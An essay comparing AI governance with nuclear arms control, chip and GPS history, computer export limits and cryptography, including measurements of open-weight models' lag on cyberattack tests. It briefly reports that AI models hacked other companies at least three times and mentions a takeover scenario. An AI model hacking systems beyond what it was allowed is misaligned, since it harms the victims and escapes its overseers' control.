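Nuclear designs, like model weights, are information that can be stolen, and Abdul Qadeer Khan stole some. But Pakistan then had to spend years building centrifuges and enriching uranium. Someone who steals model weights can skip the equivalent stage because the developer has already trained the model. Two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, whom Gibbons quotes, argued that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Even Sastry and colleagues,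 whose proposals for chip controls Hatz reviews, acknowledge that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

The copy still needs hardware to run. One of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has barely enough to hold the one-terabyte model. A criminal group could rent one such server, but a company serving millions of customers would need many. Chip controls can therefore limit how much work a foreign company or army gets out of a copied model, but they are unlikely to stop a small group from using it.

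### How long others stay behind

Open-weight models make it possible to measure AI's excludability by how long after a closed model appears anyone can download one that is as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured this lag for each major open-weight model, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model became available. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with a lag of 93 days. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days.

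Other measures of general ability show a similar lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete and puts the lag at about 4.4 months.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. The leading open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

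The two figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. A general index averages many skills, so a model can do well on it and still be weak at one of them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. Yet Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored only 32.2% overall in a British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

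A more direct comparison comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without help. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was then four to five months behind on this test but only 64 days behind on Raschka's index.

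The rest of the difference comes from when each researcher measured the lag, which grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, the models it roughly matched were four to five months old. By October those models were six to seven months old, and no better open-weight model had appeared. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after its release.

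The measured lag also depends on the type of cybersecurity test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. It was nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

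Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the lag behind the best private systems may be longer. Even so, the lag is short by nuclear standards. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and only nine countries have one today. The measured lag also depends on whether a few companies are willing to publish their weights. If Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing, the public would fall further behind, but the Chinese government would still have companies that could build such models.

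### What an inspector could see

Klyman and Piliero note that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but its chips are not radioactive, and overhead images don't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nothing on the outside of a disk shows that it holds a copy of the weights.

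Arms-control negotiators have dealt with a similar problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, begins his warnings for AI with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments abroad could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three. The treaty the two countries signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

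An AI agreement might likewise cover large training runs and leave out what nobody can check. According to Hatz's review, Baker (2023) argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the technical methods in advance. Hickey (2024) concludes from the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles that inspectors also need a way to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones, which is much harder for AI than for missiles.

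### Peaceful uses and private developers

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military programmes and that AI has none. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, since the power industry also uses enrichment and reprocessing. But an inspector can at least measure where a nuclear programme stands, because reactor fuel is enriched to about 4.5% and weapons-grade uranium to 90%. Nobody has a similar scale for language models. A system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker.

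The public would also lose more from restrictions on AI than from restrictions on nuclear material. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and that even this does not require giving the public fissile material. Mozilla's examples of open-weight AI include speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a program that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone, without needing a signal. These uses do not need a frontier model, but a rule that covered all AI would restrict them too.

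Governments built the first bombs, while private companies build nearly all advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies that have released weights, and Zhipu alone made three major releases between February and August 2026. Fewer companies are at the frontier. In the general ranking that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. A government could therefore supervise the leaders without much difficulty, but it would have to supervise many more companies, several of them abroad, to control what was available a few months later.

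Private ownership also affects incentives. A wartime bomb factory had one customer, whereas an AI company earns more as more people use its models. That encourages companies to widen access to their models, though not always to release the weights. A company that sells hosted access has its own reasons to guard the weights, since they are its most valuable property.

### Whether a defence exists

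No country has a dependable defence against a large nuclear attack, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation and on keeping the number of nuclear states small. But software owners can defend against AI-assisted hacking by repairing flaws before attackers find them, and the same models that help attackers also help with the repairs.

Even a short delay in the spread of AI cyber capabilities is useful, because defenders can use the time to repair software. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), states that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was similarly good at building attacks, according to the report, but it could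 not exploit the flaws that defenders had already repaired. Nuclear non-proliferation, by contrast, has to hold indefinitely because the targets of nuclear weapons never become safer.

A security fix protects users only after it reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read the files on a user's computer. Defenders can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but other kinds of defence, such as developing a vaccine, are much slower.

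### What scholars do with the analogy

With so many differences, it may seem strange that researchers keep returning to nuclear history. Hatz set out to find what they use it for. She searched two academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language work that combined terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA" with artificial intelligence, and then followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with nuclear history or theory, and works that made no recommendations. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas:

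- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because many of these authors were not looking for a policy to copy. Some borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and for them it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Others use the analogy to make radical ideas easier to discuss. Proposals for an international monopoly on computing power seem less eccentric because governments seriously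 considered handing the world's uranium to an international authority in 1946.

This is a good answer to critics who dismiss the analogy altogether, but it does not justify the policies they object to. Researchers can learn from the IAEA's history without showing that an IAEA for AI would work, and Hatz reports that most analyses of that idea stress its limits. Her selection of studies also favours the analogy, since people who see nothing to learn from nuclear history are unlikely to write a detailed study of it.

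### Chips for Peace

The main reply to the critics who say AI has no equivalent of uranium is that governments can control AI's inputs without assuming that chips and uranium are alike. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024) is the most developed version of this reply in nuclear terms. Its member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and withholding inputs from outsiders.

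The bargain resembles the one Eisenhower offered, but AI may suit it better in one respect. Under Atoms for Peace, a recipient got a reactor and kept it, as India did with CIRUS. A state that uses AI through hosted access doesn't hold the weights or the chips, so the supplier can cut it off if it breaks its promises. The recipient will also see this, and may prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off.

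Downloading an open-weight model is already a realistic choice for a government outside the club. AI Frontiers argues that if such models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the leading closed ones in general ability, so a government that relied on one would give up little. It would lose more if it wanted to run the model on a national scale or train its own.

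The politics are difficult too. According to Hatz's review, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint that countries also make about the nuclear regime. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the failed Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the United States and China will agree on AI until the two countries share some idea of a stable balance.

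### Which nuclear controls survive the test

Material accounting does not work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the stock unchanged. It could work for chips, which an inspector can count, although chips are harder to detect than uranium and a register of them would not cover the models already in circulation. Export controls on chips and chip-making machines can still slow rivals at the frontier and limit how much AI they can run, but they cannot keep a capability from new holders indefinitely, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty attempts to do.

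The case for state ownership and secrecy is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear technology in 1946, because private uses of AI are widespread and rival developers only months behind may discover the same methods independently. Anyone who favours either policy for AI needs an argument that does not depend on the nuclear precedent.

Safety cooperation between rivals never depended on scarcity. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared permissive action links (coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon) with the Soviet Union, and they suggest that the United States and China look for an AI equivalent. According to Hatz's review, Ding (2024) found that such sharing needs more trust as the technology becomes more complex, because explaining a safety device can reveal how the system behind it works.

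The rules for nuclear power plants carry over best, because they need only a known operator and a regulator with the right to enter the site. In the works Hatz reviewed, Wasil and colleagues would require an AI developer to demonstrate that its risks stay below a set limit, as a reactor operator must. Trout (2024) draws on nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay and requires it to carry insurance. Ortega (2025) wants developers to decide in advance which failures they will report. These rules apply to a company with an address and a data centre but not to a person who has downloaded the weights, so a regulator has to impose them before release.

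## Why advanced technology came to be built for civilian markets

Frontier AI companies sell to businesses and the public, and the armed forces are one customer among many. Chip makers have worked this way since the 1960s. People who want private firms to keep developing advanced technology argue that civilian sales make it cheaper and better, and that this benefits a government even if it cares only about its own supply.

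### The economics of many buyers

Designing a chip costs a great deal, while each further copy costs little. A company has to recover both costs from its customers:

*Cost per chip = development cost ÷ number sold + cost of making one*

Suppose a chip costs $100 million to develop and $2 to make. If an army is the only buyer and needs 100,000 chips, each one costs $1,002. If the company also sells 50 million to makers of cars and phones, the cost per chip falls to about $4 for every buyer, including the army. Similarly, training an AI model costs far more than producing any single answer, although every answer uses some computing power.

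The advantage grows over time. Factories produce fewer faulty chips as they gain experience, and profits from one generation pay for the next. Customers also find uses that a single buyer would not have looked for. Intel's first microprocessor, a general-purpose processor on one chip, began as an order from a Japanese maker of desktop calculators and went on sale in 1971.

### Noyce and the early chip market

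Robert Noyce co-founded two of the most important chip companies, Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957 and Intel in 1968. At Fairchild he worked out how to mass-produce the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had demonstrated an early version in 1958. Slomovic (1988), in the RAND Corporation history *Anteing Up*, notes that Kilby had no government funding, though his company apparently saw the military as the customer.

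Private buyers were sceptical at first. IBM, the largest private customer of the main chip firms, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. The government took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Other customers followed within a few years, as Slomovic's figures for American shipments show:

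| Year | All integrated circuits ($ million) | Bought by the government ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

The government never cut its purchases in these years, but its share fell because other customers' purchases rose from nothing to $197 million. In 1964 even Noyce thought military and space uses might still take 55% of integrated circuits in 1970, but the government's share was below that by 1966.

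Ben Thompson said in a March 2026 interview with TBPN, an online technology talk show, that Noyce decided in Intel's early days to sell chips to the government but not to design chips for it. Government orders were guaranteed, but the government would take the intellectual property and never buy in large volumes. Noyce expected each generation of chips to need more investment up front, so he wanted the largest market he could find.

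The military was also a difficult customer. Slomovic explains that it wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as the weapon that used it stayed in service. Commercial firms preferred to replace old chips with better ones.

Noyce's firms were less independent of the state than this policy suggests. According to American Affairs, Fairchild received substantial funding from the National Security Agency to develop low-power chips. Noyce and Gordon Moore later left to found Intel, partly because they were frustrated that Fairchild was slow to turn some of its research into products. Early military orders also helped create the commercial market. War on the Rocks describes how they gave chip firms a stable income while the firms improved manufacturing and cut costs. In the middle and late 1950s, the armed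 forces paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did.

This arrangement later reduced the government's influence over chipmakers. The government bought 48% of American semiconductors in 1960 but 12% in 1977, and found it increasingly hard to get advanced chips made to its requirements. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme to develop fast chips for weapons, and the programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) stayed out, partly because they feared security restrictions. In 2004, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program to secure a supply of trustworthy chips for weapons and intelligence systems.

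Thompson thinks Noyce's reasoning applies even more strongly to AI. Asked why the government doesn't just pay a company to make it a model, he answered that government contracts are worth single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's capital spending is hundreds of billions a year and approaching a trillion. "That is only sustainable and viable if you're selling to everyone," he said. Because of its cost, AI had to begin with private companies, unlike the nuclear programme, which began with the government as owner and customer.

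This explains who could afford to build the technology, but not who should control it. Thompson discusses that question in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*.

### The degraded GPS signal

The state built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for itself and at first gave the public a worse version. The satellites broadcast one signal for the military and another that anyone can use. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected the military signal to be accurate to 10 metres and the public one to 100 metres. In tests, the gap was much smaller, and a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to 300 to 500 metres.

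The Pentagon eventually settled on an accuracy of 100 metres for civilian users of GPS. In March 1990 it switched on a feature called selective availability, which added errors to the signal by varying the timing of the satellites' clocks and could send out false data about their orbits. Military receivers had the keys to remove the errors. But the Pentagon switched the feature off during the Gulf War, when it was short of military receivers and many American troops were using civilian ones.

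Civilians also found a way round the errors. A radio station whose exact position is known can calculate the error in the GPS signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By 2000, according to the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, 34 countries besides the United States had installed networks of such stations. The US Department of Transportation was building a national network, accurate to between 1 and 3 metres, that would remove errors another department had introduced.

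President Clinton ended the degradation of GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, he cited threat assessments that found this would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region when necessary, which made a permanent worldwide restriction less useful.

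Accuracy improved immediately. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a full day of readings from a fixed receiver in Kentucky before and after the change. 95% of the receiver's calculated positions fell within 45 metres of the centre on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. Officials had more cautiously predicted that accuracy for civilian users would improve from 100 metres to 20. An error of 100 metres could put a car's navigation system off by a block or two.

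A study published by the American standards agency, NIST (2020), estimated that private-sector use of GPS brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits from 1984 to 2017, with a range from $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. This was the gain over the older navigation and timing systems that businesses would otherwise have used. About 90% of the benefit came after 2010, as businesses combined GPS with smartphones and fast wireless networks. The military planners of the 1970s could hardly have foreseen most of these uses.

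However, the $1.4 trillion is the value of GPS as a whole, and the decision in 2000 doesn't account for all of it. About half comes from telecommunications, where companies use the satellites' clocks to synchronize their networks. Even the degraded signal gave the time to within a millionth of a second, which is enough for many networks. Better positioning probably mattered more for navigation and smartphone apps, where the study found $216 billion in benefits, and for managing vehicle fleets, where it found $325 billion.

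### Computers that outgrew the export rules

The United States also tried to keep fast computers from foreign armies and weapons laboratories while it was restricting exports of civilian encryption software. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a military user in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users in those countries without a licence.

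By late 1999, ordinary desktop processors had passed the lower limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, rated Motorola's G4 at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130. Apple used the G4 in its new Power Mac and advertised the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* quotes Apple's claim that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time in history. The claim was exaggerated, because under the rules GAO describes, a civilian in China could still buy one if the exporter notified the Commerce Department and no agency objected.

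The government kept raising the limits to catch up:

| Date of change | Limit for the countries of concern (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users (from January 2000), 12,300 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for everyone |

The last figure comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Between 1996 and 2002 the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, or doubled about every 15 months. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed.

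Buyers could also get round the limits by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from components that were easy to buy, when the limit was 28,000. GAO called the system ineffective for this reason. But scientists at Los Alamos told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to do much of the work by hand.

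The controls on fast computers failed because American companies sold the parts all over the world as consumer goods, not because other countries could make the computers themselves. GAO found in 1999 that American companies and their partners dominated the world market for most of these machines, and that the president's report had exaggerated foreign competition. The president's report accepted that the computers still had important military uses, such as designing aircraft and detecting submarines.

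Current controls on AI chips are easier to enforce than controls on home computers, because data-centre chips cost far more and go to fewer customers. But fixed limits on the chips also go out of date, because civilian customers keep paying for faster ones.

### What the state built first

The economic argument for private development applies only to technologies that many people want to buy. A government has to pay for anything that only a government will use. The atomic bomb is the obvious objection, because a government paid for it, ran the project and succeeded in about three years. But the bomb had no civilian customers, so a company could not have spread the cost over many buyers.

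Radar, the internet and GPS are harder to explain away, because all three have large civilian markets today. Britain and the United States developed radar rapidly for the Second World War. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, when no company had an obvious reason to build one. GPS came from military satellite programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, which the Pentagon combined in 1973. In these cases the state paid for the early work, and private firms later found most of the civilian uses.

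Chips fit this pattern only partly. Slomovic reports that private firms made almost all the major inventions without defence research money, but that the government was quick to buy the results. She is tempted to believe that the industry would have developed anyway, perhaps a few years later. Bell's telephone network needed better switches, and larger computers would eventually have needed something like the integrated circuit. Nobody can test that claim, but it suggests that the state contributed mainly as an early customer.

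*Federal Policy and Semiconductors, Hardware, and Software* notes that defence now accounts for a much smaller share of demand in all three industries than it once did. Slomovic thought in 1988 that the flow of technology from military to civilian products might already have reversed. Frontier AI came later, and began with commercial products that the armed forces then wanted to use.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, tests the concern that government research money merely replaces what companies would have spent themselves. It uses data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing. The paper therefore uses changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and international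 tension rather than on an industry's prospects.

The study found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, research that companies paid for themselves rose by roughly 5%, and productivity rose too. This is good evidence against the idea that the state should keep out of research to make room for business. It is weaker evidence for a state laboratory, because the government money went to research inside companies. Frontier AI may also differ from the average industry. If chips and skilled researchers are in short supply, a large government programme could take them from private developers.

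### Whether a government could pay for frontier AI

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual examples of what a determined state can afford. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that each took about 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year. The American economy now produces about $32 trillion a year, so Thompson's figure for AI capital spending gives:

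*$1 trillion ÷ $32 trillion = about 3%*

That is seven or eight times the share of either project. The figure is a round number from an interview, and American companies spend some of the money on data centres abroad. Even half that share would be about four times Apollo's peak share.

The United States could raise this money in an emergency, since its spending on the Second World War peaked at more than a third of output. But in peacetime, 3% of output is about as much as the whole defence budget. To replace all private AI investment, the government would have to double its defence spending or cut other programmes heavily.

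A state that wanted a frontier model only for its own use could spend much less than the industry does, because companies build many of their data centres to serve paying customers. Thompson put the cost of a model at hundreds of millions of dollars, excluding data centres. A programme on Apollo's scale in today's economy would have about $130 billion a year, enough to pay for many such models and a great deal of computing power. The United States could therefore probably fund a frontier developer, but not easily the whole industry.

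A government that took over AI would still depend on the civilian market for its chips. The Manhattan Project built its own plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium, whereas a government AI project would buy chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. Those companies can afford to improve their chips every year or two because private customers buy so many of them. If the commercial market shrank, the government would have to pay for more of that progress itself.

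### Fast development and wide release

The history of chips is good evidence that companies with many customers develop a general-purpose technology faster than a state that buys only for itself. The Soviet state ran its own chip industry, spent decades copying American designs, and stayed behind. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet economy had many other problems, but the Pentagon's own difficulties in getting advanced chips support the same conclusion.

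A developer needs many paying customers to recover its costs, but that doesn't mean the public should get everything it builds, because not every customer has to use the strongest version. GPS still has encrypted signals that only the military and other authorised users can read. Fable's customers likewise help pay for Mythos, which most of them cannot use.

Restrictions reduce a developer's income, some far more than others. Few customers would stop paying for a model because it refuses to write code to attack power stations, but many would if it refused to write software at all. A company that delays a model's release for months also loses sales that could have funded the next one. A government can use the economic argument to estimate what a restriction costs, but it also needs to know how much harm the restriction prevents.

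The argument also supports paid access better than open-weight release. A company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell the same model without sharing the cost of training it. Open release does have the other advantage of a wide market, since more people can adapt the model and find new uses for it. But Clinton could offer everyone an accurate GPS signal partly because the military could still deny it in a war zone, whereas a developer can't deny anyone access to weights it has published.

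## The argument that wide access keeps people safe

A company may need millions of customers to pay for frontier AI, but that doesn't make the public safer for having it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that wide access does make people safer. On 10 August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, about superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human ability. He expects people to be using it within a few years, and his case for giving it to everyone runs as follows:

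1. People have different values and competing interests. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in markets and democratic government.
3. If only a few people, companies or governments hold superintelligence, everyone else loses the power to check them.
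4. Wide distribution is therefore safer than concentration.

Zuckerberg gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford better help. He reasons the same way about hacking. If only one person had superintelligent hacking ability, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to secure every system.

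A court case is a favourable example because a judge can reject either side's bad arguments. A hacker faces no judge, chooses the victim and the moment, and has to succeed only once. The example also assumes that both sides have equally good lawyers. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still have the better lawyer.

Wide use is also different from wide control. Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have personal agents, AI systems that act on their behalf, and says Meta will release "some" of its models openly. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with him that open-source AI is important, but objects that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg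 accepts that no one, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, though he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

### What Meta stands to gain

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes how Meta would profit from much of what Zuckerberg proposes. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta build them, and looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits over the works it used. Legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's answers) would let it learn from stronger competitors. The essay never mentions advertising, which brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

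Mike Masnick, who has long argued for a decentralised internet, agrees with Zuckerberg about open models but does not trust him to deliver them. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (Techdirt, 2026), he recalls that Facebook closed off much of the open web and sued a company that built on its service. He thinks Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power only when Meta fell behind in AI.

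This is a reason to examine closely what Zuckerberg takes for granted, especially that rival holders of superintelligence would balance one another. It doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and companies that sell hosted access also profit when governments distrust open-weight models.

### Whether many holders would balance one another

Zuckerberg made his case for wide access in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that nobody can count on a stable balance. He points out that Cold War strategists spent careers looking for one between two nuclear powers, while a balance based on wide access to AI would have 8.3 billion players. He adds that even if a balance eventually emerged, the world might first go through a period of destructive attacks.

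The nuclear comparison fits only partly, because software owners can fix flaws in their software and do not have to rely on the threat of retaliation. But wider access to advanced AI also means more people looking for new flaws to exploit, and victims cannot retaliate if they do not know who attacked them.

Zuckerberg writes that society must always give those who keep criminals in check more resources than the criminals have, so his argument does not rely on equal power. He expects defenders, including the police and the military, to have more computing power and sometimes better models. This makes his position more plausible, but it requires some of the concentration he warns against. Wroe adds that unrestricted access and absolute power are not the only options, because elected governments can regulate access without keeping AI for themselves.

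The balance could also collapse if an AI system learned to improve itself. Zuckerberg acknowledges this and suggests that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of power. Suppose it ran on 2% of the world's computing power and nobody else shared the gain. It could then match 200% of today's computing power, while everyone else combined would have 98%. People could keep the larger share only if the system had less than 1% of the hardware.

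Zuckerberg answers that several companies might reach this point together. He says Meta and others should build enough data centres to compete, while devoting a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals. But in this example, devoting most of the computing power to those goals would not be enough unless the improvements also spread quickly.

Platformer's columnist makes the more basic objection that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds AI and neglects whether the holder can control it. A billion agents can check one another on their users' behalf only if they do what those users want. According to Chan and Ortutay, AI models had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and one of the models was Meta's.

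Zuckerberg replies that people will not trust an agent with their affairs unless it is aligned, meaning that it pursues their goals. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved alignment. This does not follow, because people can only judge what they see an agent do, and an agent may behave well for years in ordinary tasks and still fail in a situation that nobody has tried. Billions of copies of one model could also fail in the same way at the same time.

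### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power but does not think spreading AI is enough. He thinks people should speed up some technologies more than others, favouring those that help them protect themselves without handing more power to a central authority. He calls this approach "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

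In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains what goes wrong if any part is missing:

- If technology spreads without favouring defence, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and staying in charge permanently.
- If a central authority runs the defence, the authority may itself be the danger.
- If people try to slow all progress, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but he doesn't think such strategies can work for ever.

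Buterin developed the point about concentration in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and in one version a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that defence is hopeless precisely when one party gets far ahead. He therefore wants capabilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance, but he rejects the idea that open-sourcing frontier AI makes it good to speed up its development.

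Buterin also accepts restrictions that Zuckerberg would probably resist. He favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. In *d/acc* he suggests making users, AI companies and even the owners of hacked equipment liable for damage, so that they all have a reason to take care. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, while home computers would be exempt.

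He insists that such rules should also apply to armed forces, because he considers militaries and those close to them the main source of the danger. A treaty that exempted militaries would take advanced AI out of civilian hands, because only militaries would be allowed to develop it.

The critics' objection that Buterin found most compelling was that stronger defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive in a few years. He concedes that his arguments are speculative and become more convincing the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

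### Civilian cryptography

Cryptography is a historical test of this argument, because American officials spent about 25 years trying to restrict civilian encryption and then largely gave up. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments dominated the field until the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear, an idea web browsers still use.

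The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had reason to worry about messages it couldn't read. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that publishing or presenting cryptography research might break arms export rules. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyer thought the university could protect a professor more easily. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but lifted it after protests.

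Congress had made nuclear weapon designs "born secret" but not cryptography, so the NSA had to rely largely on persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, and research continued in the open.

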